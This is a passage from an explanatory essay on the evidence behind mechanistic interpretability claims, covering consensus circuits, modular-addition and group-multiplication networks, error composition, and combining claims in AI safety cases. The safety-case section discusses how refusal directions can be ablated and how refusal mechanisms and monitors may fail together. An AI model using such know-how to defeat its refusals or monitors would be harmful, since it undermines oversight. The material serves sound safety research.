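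Passing a random-network control gives some support for the link between an analysis and the network, because it shows that the method has picked up something the network learned. The network may not use what the method picked up, however, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting the artefacts that this control detects a low bar.

### Interventions that separate rivals

The same paper uses a small example to show a harder problem, which is that different circuits can be equally faithful. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If B is ablated by setting it to 0, A alone reproduces every output, and B does the same if A is ablated. The circuits "A", "B" and "A and B" therefore all get perfect faithfulness scores. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between "A" and "B", because they are the same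 size.

Extra interventions do help distinguish the circuits. When the input is 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B still predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way, so only the circuit that contains both A and B remains.

In this example we know which intervention to try, but in a large network the main difficulty is finding it. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one when the two look and weigh the same and only a magnet can distinguish them.

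Interventions are most informative when researchers have not already used them to find the analysis, because a search that selects circuits for doing well under patching will produce circuits that pass that test. A better test is to settle on the analysis first, choose a different kind of change, and write down what the analysis and its best rival each predict before looking at the result. Darade and Thorat's experiment on finding digits, which tested a specific prediction of the textbook solution, came close to this.

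A correct prediction supports only the part of the explanation it was derived from. For example, the 2022 study's correct prediction about an extra Mary supports the claim that GPT-2 small responds to repetition, but not the whole three-step procedure.

### Agreement between settings

An analysis may also depend on settings that somebody chose arbitrarily, as Mahale found with thousands of ways to search for the same circuit. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes to keep only what survives a change of settings. The method starts from the attribution graph for a single prompt. Researchers prune these graphs to make them readable, using one threshold for features and another for connections. Parekh prunes the graph several times with different pairs of thresholds and gives each connection *e* a stability score:

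*s*(*e*) = (the number of pruned graphs that contain *e*) / (the number of pruned graphs)

The consensus circuit contains the connections that score 1. The settings need to include some that are strict about features and lenient about connections, and some that are the reverse. If one setting were strictest about both, its graph would be contained in all the others, and the consensus would be that graph.

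Parekh tried nine settings on 50 prompts for Gemma 2 2B and 20 for Llama 3.2 1B, all short factual or arithmetic questions. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of the pruned graphs, yet on average they retained 81% of the full graph's influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. These percentages are puzzling because a random selection of the same size should retain far less, yet the consensus beat random selections on only 37 of the 50 Gemma prompts.

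An intervention gives better evidence. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus features with those from a prompt that had a different answer. This moved the output towards the other answer 57% as far as replacing every feature in the union did, compared with 20% for replacing the same number of random features.

Since all the pruned graphs come from one attribution graph, their agreement shows only that a connection does not depend on a particular threshold. If the replacement model has the wrong wiring, as the lookup table that imitated the XOR network did, every pruned graph can contain the mistake. Stability also correlated only weakly with how much ablation changed the output (rank correlation 0.29).

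### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can try a method on networks whose mechanism they already know to check that it doesn't just produce a convincing story every time, which would make it useless. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 circuits from InterpBench to test whether language models can explain a circuit that has already been located. Each of the circuits' 163 components has a known job because the network follows a short program. In one circuit, an MLP marks every "x" in a sequence and an attention head averages the marks, which gives the share of x's so far.

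In the HyVE system, a language model examines one component at a time, proposes what it does, and writes code for an intervention that could refute the proposal. If the proposal fails, the model can try again, up to three attempts in all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned 79% of components to the correct category out of five, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at working out what whole circuits were for, getting 83% of them right.

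The stronger models' proposals nearly always fitted what the models had observed, but testing the proposals was harder. On a sample of 17 components, human judges rated GPT-5.4's planned experiments the best, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded.

An agent can also reach the right answer without any evidence about the mechanism. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four others it never loaded the network and inferred the task from examples of inputs and outputs.

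Success on known networks doesn't guarantee success on others. Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama 3 8B uses, or appears to use, to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct and none wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done so well on the built circuits, they rated one correct and seven wrong. Gemini often mistook signals that only correlated with the answer for causes of it. Nobody designed Llama's circuit, so the judges relied on reference answers that Khan and colleagues derived from their own interventions, and those answers could be wrong.

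### Do two networks share an explanation?

We need to know whether two networks work in the same way before we can extend a finding from one to the other. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine this without first describing how either network works. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

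Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation. They change components outside a network's circuit and treat the resulting variant as another implementation of the same interpretation. They then check whether the original's activations are closer to the variant's or to the second network's. Their score, congruity, is 1 if the variant is closer half the time, as we would expect if the two networks were interchangeable, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

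They first tried this on networks with known interpretations. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks from each. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. Congruity was high between networks from the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

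They then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of choosing the right name. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models.

This is evidence for the link to the phenomenon, because it concerns whether a result carries over to other networks. But models in the same family share their training text and much of their design, which might make their activations similar even if they did the task differently. A harder test would compare networks that share these features but divide up the task differently, such as the ten training runs of Pythia-160m. The method also relies on the circuits, because if a circuit leaves out something important, changing the components outside it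 can change the interpretation.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is one of the most favourable cases, because researchers have studied it in many ways. It is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon memorised these pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low before rising to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

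Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places each number *a* at an angle *wa* on a circle, which it represents by a cosine and a sine. It adds two angles using the identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives each possible answer *c* the score

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

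which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

On an ordinary clock, the numbers are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The cosine of the sum of the angles is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the sine is −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the angle of 1. The answer 1 has a score of 1, 2 has a score of 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, has a score of −1.

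With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be so close together that the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network avoids this by using five circles, with *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. Adding 1 to a number moves it by that circle's *k* places. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the next number about −2.

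Several kinds of evidence support this account. The embeddings use only six of the 56 possible frequencies (the values of *k*), and later parts of the network rely on five of these. The weights that produce the output use ten quantities from the MLP, which closely match the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*) for each of the five frequencies. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas. This raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

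All this is very unlikely to be true of a network that had only memorised pairs. The account also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much earlier versions of the network depended on the five frequencies, and found that the circuit had formed gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs jumped. The jump came as the network discarded what it had memorised.

### The Clock and the Pizza

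A similar network may still combine the angles differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention is constant, using the numbers from 0 to 58. The paper calls Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock. The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines together, which attention can do only if it varies with the input.

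They concluded that the network with constant attention averages the two points on the circle instead. The midpoint lies somewhere inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on the sum of the two numbers, so the network can work out the answer from the line. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the lines divide the disc into slices. The score for an answer *c* is

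|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, because their midpoint moves towards the centre. On an ordinary clock, the right answers would get these scores:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 | 0 |

The 9 and the 3 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and every answer scores 0. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that pairs handled badly by one can be handled better by others. When Zhong and colleagues left the network with constant attention only one circle, it got 33% of pairs right, compared with 91% with three circles.

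When each circle was considered separately, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula for 75%. If nobody had thought of the Pizza formula, 75% might have seemed good enough. Both algorithms put numbers on circles and use a few frequencies, so much of the evidence for the Clock would also appear in a Pizza network.

Since then, others have questioned whether these are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as ways of carrying out a single, more abstract procedure, which splits the problem into a few simpler ones and combines the results. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally in trained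 networks. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network from Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons by frequency, and looked at the inputs to each group for every pair of numbers. In both networks, the pairs formed a filled disc, as midpoints do, whereas the Clock should have given a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks also showed very similar patterns with either kind of attention.

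This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network are alike at that stage, but weaker evidence that they use the same algorithm throughout. Zhong and colleagues had measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how little a network's scores depend on the distance between the two numbers. The result was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network, and anyone who claims that both use the same algorithm would have to explain that difference.

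Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues still used the distinction in November 2026. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, they trained networks without attention to add numbers from 0 to 30, using many learning rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same computation with angles, which their checks distinguished from Zhong and colleagues' alternative. But the number of neurons performing the computation varied widely. In a layer of 256 neurons, the effective number was about 154 under a standard rule and 254 when the researchers made the learning signal equally strong for every neuron.

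So there is very good evidence that these networks represent numbers as angles, across many designs and training methods. How they combine the angles is less certain. A list of the neurons involved would be a poor explanation of how such networks add, because the list would depend so much on how each network was trained.

### Using an analysis in a proof

Nanda and colleagues' network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so trying them all proves how accurate it is. This takes no understanding of the network and quickly becomes impossible with longer inputs. A compact proof uses an analysis to prove a limit on a network's errors with less work than checking every input.

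Suppose that, in the algorithm, the right answer always leads every other answer by at least *g*, and that the network's scores never differ from the algorithm's by more than *e*. The difference can lower the right answer's score by at most *e* and raise a wrong answer's by at most *e*. The network must therefore be right on every input if

*g* > 2*e*

For example, if the lead is at least 4 and no score is off by more than 1.5, the network's lead is at least 1.

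The hard part is finding *e* from the weights. Nanda and colleagues' formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, but this is an average and sets no limit on the worst case. A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the analysis leaves out, so an incomplete analysis may give a limit too loose to be useful. A short proof that gives a tight limit is good evidence that the analysis has captured something real about the network. It also rules out hidden failures on the inputs it covers. But, as with the two factorial programs, a proof about outputs doesn't establish what the intermediate steps are.

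*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for two-layer networks in which each neuron responds to one frequency. Individual neurons give noisy signals, but if their phases are spread evenly round the circle, the noise cancels out, much as individual mistakes do in a majority vote. This explains why a network with that structure works, but researchers still have to check that a particular network has it. The proof also uses neurons that square their input, while the networks in the main experiments use ReLU.

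### When agreement counts for less

Two pieces of evidence provide less combined support if one mistake could have produced both. The two 2025 papers that play down the difference between the Clock and the Pizza share several authors, and the second takes its description of first-layer neurons from the first. An error in that description would weaken both arguments.

Modular multiplication shows how a shared assumption can mislead people. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), an earlier study had found that networks trained on this task used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. A clear pattern appears only when the numbers are reordered as successive powers of one number. For example, in multiplication that wraps round at 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 (the second power) by 6 (the third), we can add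 the exponents to get the fifth power, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives 12, which also wraps round to 5.

A network can therefore multiply by adding angles if it arranges the numbers by exponent. Someone who looks for waves with the numbers in their ordinary order (1, 2, 3 and so on) will see a jumble. More data, new random seeds and other thresholds would give the same jumble, and this agreement would make the wrong conclusion look more secure. CIRCUS has the same limitation. Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from methods that would go wrong in different ways, such as reading the weights, intervening on activations and predicting errors on new inputs.

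### Evidence from outside the network and the task

Researchers can't establish the link to the phenomenon by testing one network on one task, however thoroughly they test it. Someone who had only Zhong and colleagues' standard transformer could compare it with random networks, remove every frequency in turn and prove a limit on its errors. None of this would reveal that a network with constant attention gives much lower scores to numbers that are far apart, which Zhong and colleagues found by training another network.

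It would also not show how language models add. Khan and colleagues mention a 2025 study that found numbers arranged in a helix inside language models. That is a good reason to look for a similar method in those models, but researchers still have to test for it, on ordinary text as well as sums.

The name that researchers give to a phenomenon needs outside evidence too, as with the "honesty" feature that might really track formality.

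For refusal, the outside evidence might come from reading whole replies instead of their first few words, from new kinds of harmful request, or from models trained by other companies. Each of these varies something the original experiment held fixed. How many of them a study needs depends on how much it claims. It needs none if it makes a claim only about how often particular models start their replies to a fixed set of requests with a refusal phrase.

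## Why can claims with unsupported links not simply be combined?

Someone deciding whether to trust a network usually has to combine several interpretability results. One way is chaining, which links each claim to the next. For example, the first claim might be that a circuit produces the network's answers, the second that an algorithm describes that circuit, and the third that what the algorithm does on the test prompts is what people mean by refusal. Another way is joining, which draws a conclusion from claims made in separate studies. For example, one team reports where a model detects harmful requests, another reports which direction makes it refuse, and a reader concludes that the model refuses because it has detected harm.

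Both can lead from true claims to a false conclusion. In a chain, each claim has to start from exactly what the previous one established, so an algorithm that describes one circuit can't be attached to evidence about another. Joined claims come from people who may never have compared notes. In either case, the claims have to agree on four points:

- They must measure the same quantity. How far the right answer leads is a different quantity from how often it wins.
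- They must use the same interventions, including the same kind of ablation.
- They must cover the same inputs.
- They must mean the same thing by any term they share.

Published studies often differ on these points. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may study the same behaviour using circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, of transcoder features, or of single neurons. Joshi and colleagues add that words like "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities and interventions in different papers.

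### Four links at 80%

Suppose an argument has four links and we are 80% sure of each. If the links are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

So every step is probably right, but the argument as a whole is more likely to fail than to hold. (Its conclusion may still be true for some other reason.)

If the links are not independent, the chance that all four hold can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 80% if the links can only fail together, for example through a mislabelled set of prompts that every study used. It is 20% if no two links can fail together, because the four 20% chances of failure then add up to 80%.

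The figure of 41% is also right if each 80% is our confidence in a link given that the earlier links hold. This is often easier to estimate, because we can consider how sure we are of the algorithm if the circuit is correct, without considering what the algorithm would mean if the circuit were wrong.

Dependence between links matters less when each link is strong. If four links are each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is at least 80%, and it is 81% if they are independent. But a faithfulness score does not measure how likely a link is to hold. For example, a circuit can keep 87% of a network's lead without being 87% likely to be the right circuit.

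Testing only the end of the chain doesn't show whether each link holds. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. If the test fails, the fault may lie in the choice of parts or in the descriptions. If it passes, two faults may have cancelled out. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A system doubles its input and then adds 3. The proposed explanation first triples the input, then takes two thirds of the result and adds 3. For an input of 3, the first step gives 6 in the system and 9 in the explanation, but both end at 9. The outputs match for every input, though the explanation is wrong about both steps.

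### Two parts that are "not needed"

Suppose A and B are both 1 in the earlier network, which outputs 1 if either is 1. One researcher ablates A, sees no change in the output, and reports that A is not needed. Another does the same with B. Both reports are true, but they can't be combined to conclude that the network needs neither A nor B, because ablating both changes the output to 0.

Real networks have this kind of redundancy. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads take over when researchers ablate the name movers. Researchers can look for such cases by ablating components together, but GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three.

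Ablating everything together isn't a safe shortcut either. One of the test cases that Méloux and colleagues built has the output

*y* = *m* OR (*a* XOR *b*)

and an explanation that mentions only *m*, treating *a* and *b* as irrelevant. Suppose all three are 0, so the output is 0. Changing both *a* and *b* to 1 leaves it at 0, because XOR is true only when its inputs differ. Changing just one of them makes the output 1. In the OR network, only the joint change reveals the dependence, whereas here only the separate changes do.

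Méloux and colleagues used cases like this to test more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation on ten systems whose correct explanations are known. The systems include an adder circuit, a simulated gas and a transformer that ranks three numbers. Only scores based on interventions reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when the interventions also covered the parts that the explanation left out. All ten systems are far simpler than a language model, for which researchers still have to find the relevant interventions.

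### When do errors add up?

Every link in a chain is an approximation. If a circuit is close to the network and an algorithm is close to the circuit, the error between the algorithm and the network is at most the sum of the two errors, provided that both were measured on the same inputs using a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. Many faithfulness scores use the KL divergence, which does not satisfy it, so the combined error can be larger than the sum.

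Suppose the network says "yes" with a probability of 50%, the circuit with 10% and the algorithm with 1%:

| Comparison | KL divergence | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Network and circuit | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Circuit and algorithm | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Network and algorithm | 1.61 | 0.49 |

The differences in probability add up exactly. The two KL divergences add up to less than 0.7, but the divergence for the whole chain is more than twice their sum. This happens because KL weights each mistake by how often the first model in the comparison gives that answer. The algorithm's low probability of "yes" adds little to the divergence from a circuit that outputs "yes" 10% of the time, but much more to the divergence from a network that outputs it half the time.

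Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, show the same problem with a model of two air conditioners and the temperature of a room. They simplify the model first by ignoring one air conditioner, then by ignoring the other. With both air conditioners on their highest setting, the two steps have KL divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52. The original model gives a 39% chance that the temperature will be above the bottom of its scale, while the final model gives 0.01%. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the total divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence of each step is arbitrarily small.

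They therefore use a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which depends on how much an outcome reveals about which of two models produced it. For each step, the modeller must say which detailed variables each simplified variable stands for, how to calculate its value from theirs, and how to carry out each simplified intervention on the detailed model. The error of a step is the largest distance for any simplified intervention. With this measure, the errors of the two steps are 0.2 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37. They prove that the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors for the steps.

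Cholesterol shows why the details of an intervention matter. Total cholesterol combines two kinds, LDL and HDL. If doctors lower it only with a few similar diets, the effect may be fairly predictable. If they can use any diet, "lower total cholesterol" can mean very different changes to LDL and HDL. A study of the similar diets therefore can't supply a link in an argument about diets in general. Two interpretability studies may differ in the same way if both "remove" a component, but one replaces it with zeros and the other with signals from another prompt.

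Méloux and colleagues prove a similar bound for their own measure, the causal abstraction error. It is the average disagreement between an explanation and a system over a range of interventions:

error(network, algorithm) ≤ error(network, circuit) + error(circuit, algorithm)

Their proof measures disagreement by total variation, which for a yes-or-no answer is the difference in probability. It also requires the separate tests to use compatible interventions. Roughly, the tests must intervene on the circuit in the same ways and in the same proportions, and carrying out an intervention in two stages must be equivalent to carrying it out directly. If the circuit matches the network perfectly, the algorithm's error for the network equals its error for the circuit. A weaker bound holds for KL when the models' probabilities never differ by more than a fixed factor, but it includes an extra term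 that can be much larger than the errors.

This bound applies only to the average error, though. An average error of 0.01 could mean complete failure on one intervention in a hundred, possibly the one that matters.

Both results concern successive simplifications of a whole model. Checking a single explanation piece by piece is riskier. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) proves that an explanation can be perfect from X to Y and from Y to Z, yet wrong from X to Z. Suppose X is a coin toss, Z copies X, and Y is an unrelated toss, but the explanation treats all three as unrelated coin tosses. In both the system and the explanation, setting X has no effect on Y, and setting Y has no effect on Z. But setting X determines Z only in the system. Neither of the separate checks could detect this, because X affects Z without going through Y.

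These theorems help with the link to the network if someone has measured the error of each step under suitable conditions. They cover the last step of most chains, from an algorithm to refusal in general, only if someone first specifies what counts as refusal and which inputs the claim includes.

### Two meanings of "refusal"

Suppose one study finds that a model refuses whenever a certain direction in its activations is strongly active. Another finds that when the model refuses, the user gets no usable instructions. It seems to follow that whenever the direction is active, the user gets no usable instructions.

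But the first study counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", while the second read whole replies and counted only those that withheld help. A model that apologises and then gives the instructions refuses only by the first definition. Both studies can be correct and the argument still fails, because "refuses" changes meaning partway through. Logicians call this equivocation.

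The same mistake can happen when two studies define refusal identically. One may report that refusal is "in" layer 10 because a probe can predict it there, and another that refusal is "in" layer 15 because changing the activations there changes the reply. Someone combining these results might conclude that layer 10 computes whether to refuse and layer 15 uses the result. But the first result is only an association, the lowest rung of the causal ladder, so the network may never use what the probe found. Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the exact quantity they are estimating and which interventions define it. This would make both mistakes much easier to see, though a reader would still have to compare the definitions.

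### Putting circuits together

Researchers have also tried to combine circuits directly. If a network does complex tasks by reusing simpler abilities, they should be able to find a circuit for each ability and put the circuits together.

*Circuit Compositions* (2024) provides some evidence that circuits can be combined. It identifies circuits in a language model for ten operations that edit strings of symbols. Circuits for similar operations shared many components and partly worked on each other's tasks. Combining circuits through set operations, such as taking everything in either of two circuits, produced circuits for more complex abilities. The conditions were favourable because the circuits all came from one network and the inputs all came from one artificial grammar. Circuits from separate studies rarely have this much in common.

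According to *CircuitTree* (2026), earlier work combined a handful of circuits at most, and judged the result by whether it could still do the tasks each circuit was selected for. Passing that test shows that the circuits don't interfere with each other much, but they may still be unable to work together on a new task. *CircuitTree* attempts the harder task of building a syllable classifier from circuits that each recognise a single speech sound, taken from a network based on the speech model HuBERT. Success would show that these circuits are sufficient for recognising syllables, but not that any existing network recognises syllables by combining them.

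*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) addresses that question more directly. It merges the circuits for two subtasks and compares the result with the circuit found for the combined task. It treats the claim that the merged circuit can replace the other as a conjecture to test, which seems right, because the claim could fail in a simple way. For example, a network might be able to add two numbers, double a number, and double a sum. The connection that passes the sum to the doubling components does nothing when the network only adds or only doubles, so a search on the two separate tasks would leave it out. The merged circuit would then contain both abilities but have no way to double a sum.

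Merging two circuits can also change what each one does, because each now receives signals from the other that were absent when it was tested alone. This is another case of context distortion, and the merged circuit may score poorly on faithfulness even if both circuits scored well separately.

### Three accounts of the same task

The most instructive attempt to reconcile separate claims concerns a small network that learns to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement. Given the two, the network has to output that single rearrangement. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group, and the task is known as group multiplication. Addition on a clock is a simpler example.

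Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that such networks multiply matrices. We can write each rearrangement as a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined rearrangement. In their account, the network looks up the grids for its two inputs, *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and then gives each possible answer *c* the score

trace(*ρ*(*a*) *ρ*(*b*) *ρ*(*c*⁻¹))

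where *ρ*(*a*) is the grid for *a*, *c*⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. With the most obvious choice of grids, the trace counts the cards that end up where they started. If *c* is the right answer, undoing it puts all five cards back, so the right answer gets the highest score. The networks use more compact grids, but the principle is the same.

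Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the network tests whether many simple conditions hold, such as whether the card that starts on top ends up at the bottom. For this condition, a neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places in the pack. It takes the number of the place to which the first rearrangement moves the top card, and subtracts the number of the place from which the second moves a card to the bottom. The result is 0 if the two places are the same, in which case the top card ends up at the bottom, and nonzero otherwise. A neuron passes on only positive results, so other neurons handle the negative ones. With five cards and five places there are 25 such conditions, and together they identify the combined rearrangement.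 In this example, a coset is the set of all rearrangements that move a particular card to a particular place.

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their own account equally well. For instance, the network's scores follow the trace, which counts the cards that *c* puts in the same place as the right answer does. A network that checks individual cards would produce the same count. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number.

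They also tested predictions of their own. If the network relies on whether a sum is 0, then reversing the signs of both contributions should do no harm, but reversing only one should ruin its accuracy. Accuracy was 100% with both signs reversed and 0% with only one reversed. When they let neurons pass on negative sums as positive ones, the network's loss fell even further, which their account predicts and the matrix account does not.

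Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but that neither fully explained how the neurons work together. Each neuron uses the numbers from a single kind of matrix, as the first study found, and responds to cosets, as the second found. They proved that a neuron's response to one of its inputs has both properties only if it has a more specific structure. The matrices move a small set of points among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron moves its corners onto one another, and the neuron responds to where one of those points goes. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every pair of points. Together, these neurons give each answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the right one.

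This explained why networks learn one kind of matrix for rearranging five cards much more often than another kind of the same size, which had puzzled readers of the first study. The common kind needs at least 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the rare kind needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then tried to turn the accounts into proofs of accuracy for 100 trained networks. Using their own account, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. They could guarantee nothing for about half of the networks, and on inspection many of these did not fit the account. Using the coset account, they could guarantee nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues treat this result cautiously, because they had to decide how to turn an informal account into a proof and may have been too pessimistic at some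 steps. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results were in the same direction as before, so the successful predictions were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this history to argue for better auditing. They describe the first two accounts as "partially correct, yet incomparable" because of differences in method. "Incomparable" seems too strong, since Stander and colleagues copied the earlier set-up exactly, which allowed Wu and colleagues to compare the accounts precisely. The findings about neurons could be combined because they concerned the same quantities in the same kind of network, and together they implied more than either did alone. But the claims about the whole algorithm went beyond the evidence in both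 studies, so a compromise between them, such as saying that the network "multiplies matrices by asking about cosets", would have had no evidence behind it.

Later theoretical work has built on the third account. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes it as unifying the first two, and finds that its main claim is essentially equivalent to a property of networks constructed differently. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies the same task for any finite group. But Wu and colleagues themselves claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined, all of which learned to rearrange five cards.

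### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence that developers can use, including mechanistic evidence, test results and comparisons.

An argument from interpretability in a safety case is nearly always a chain of claims. To show that a model will not help anyone plan an attack, a developer might argue that a certain direction makes the model refuse, that the direction is active for every request of this kind, that a model which refuses gives no help, and that the model behaves the same way inside the finished product. Each claim needs its own evidence. If the developer is 80% sure of each, they can be between 20% and 80% sure that all four are true. The safety case then depends mainly on its other evidence,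 though the model may still be safe.

Safety cases also combine claims about separate safeguards. If a refusal mechanism and a monitor each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both could be anything from 0% to 10%. It is 1% if the failures are independent, but it is likely to be near the top of that range if both safeguards rely on the same signal, or if attackers look for prompts that defeat both. Findings about separate components can't simply be combined either, as in the OR network. One team may show that removing a component leaves refusals unchanged, and another may show the same for a second component. A developer who removes both to make the model cheaper to run could remove the model's ability to refuse.

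A developer may also draw on analyses that disagree. In Mahale's study, for example, the two most common statements disagreed about which layers matter. A safety case that took one claim from each of two competent analysts could therefore contain a contradiction that nobody notices.

Lan and colleagues propose tools that would trace each claim back to the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on. If an assumption proved false, the system would mark everything that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people who followed those claims. This would be very useful for long chains, where a reader of the conclusion may not know that an early link has failed. They also suggest calculating each claim's probability from the claims that support it. That number would be misleading unless the system also recorded how the claims depend on one another, since four links at 80% can combine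 to give very different totals. The system would also have to record definitions, or it would fail to flag the argument about refusal. The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet have the community of users it needs.

### Combining claims within their scope

Researchers can still build on one another's results if each claim states its scope and is combined with others only within that scope. In the OR network, the accurate findings are "A is not needed while B is on" and "B is not needed while A is on". Together, these don't imply that A and B can both be removed.

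For the same reason, *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. The paper audits ten well-known studies, including the one on GPT-2 small.

The refusal results show how a valid combination might work. After the experimenters removed one direction, at most 1.4% of the replies to 572 harmful requests opened with a refusal phrase. Suppose somebody reads the same replies in full and finds that another 3% withhold help without opening with such a phrase. Then at most 4.4% of the replies withhold help. The percentages can be added because both describe the same replies from the same altered models, and the second covers only replies that the first leaves out. They could not be added if the 3% came from replies by the original models, because removing the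 direction may change how the opening of a reply relates to the rest.

A combined claim covers only the cases its parts have in common. If one study covers English requests to five models and another covers requests in many languages to one of those models, together they support a conclusion only about English requests to that one model. Each further study can narrow the scope again, until the conclusion is sound but of little use.

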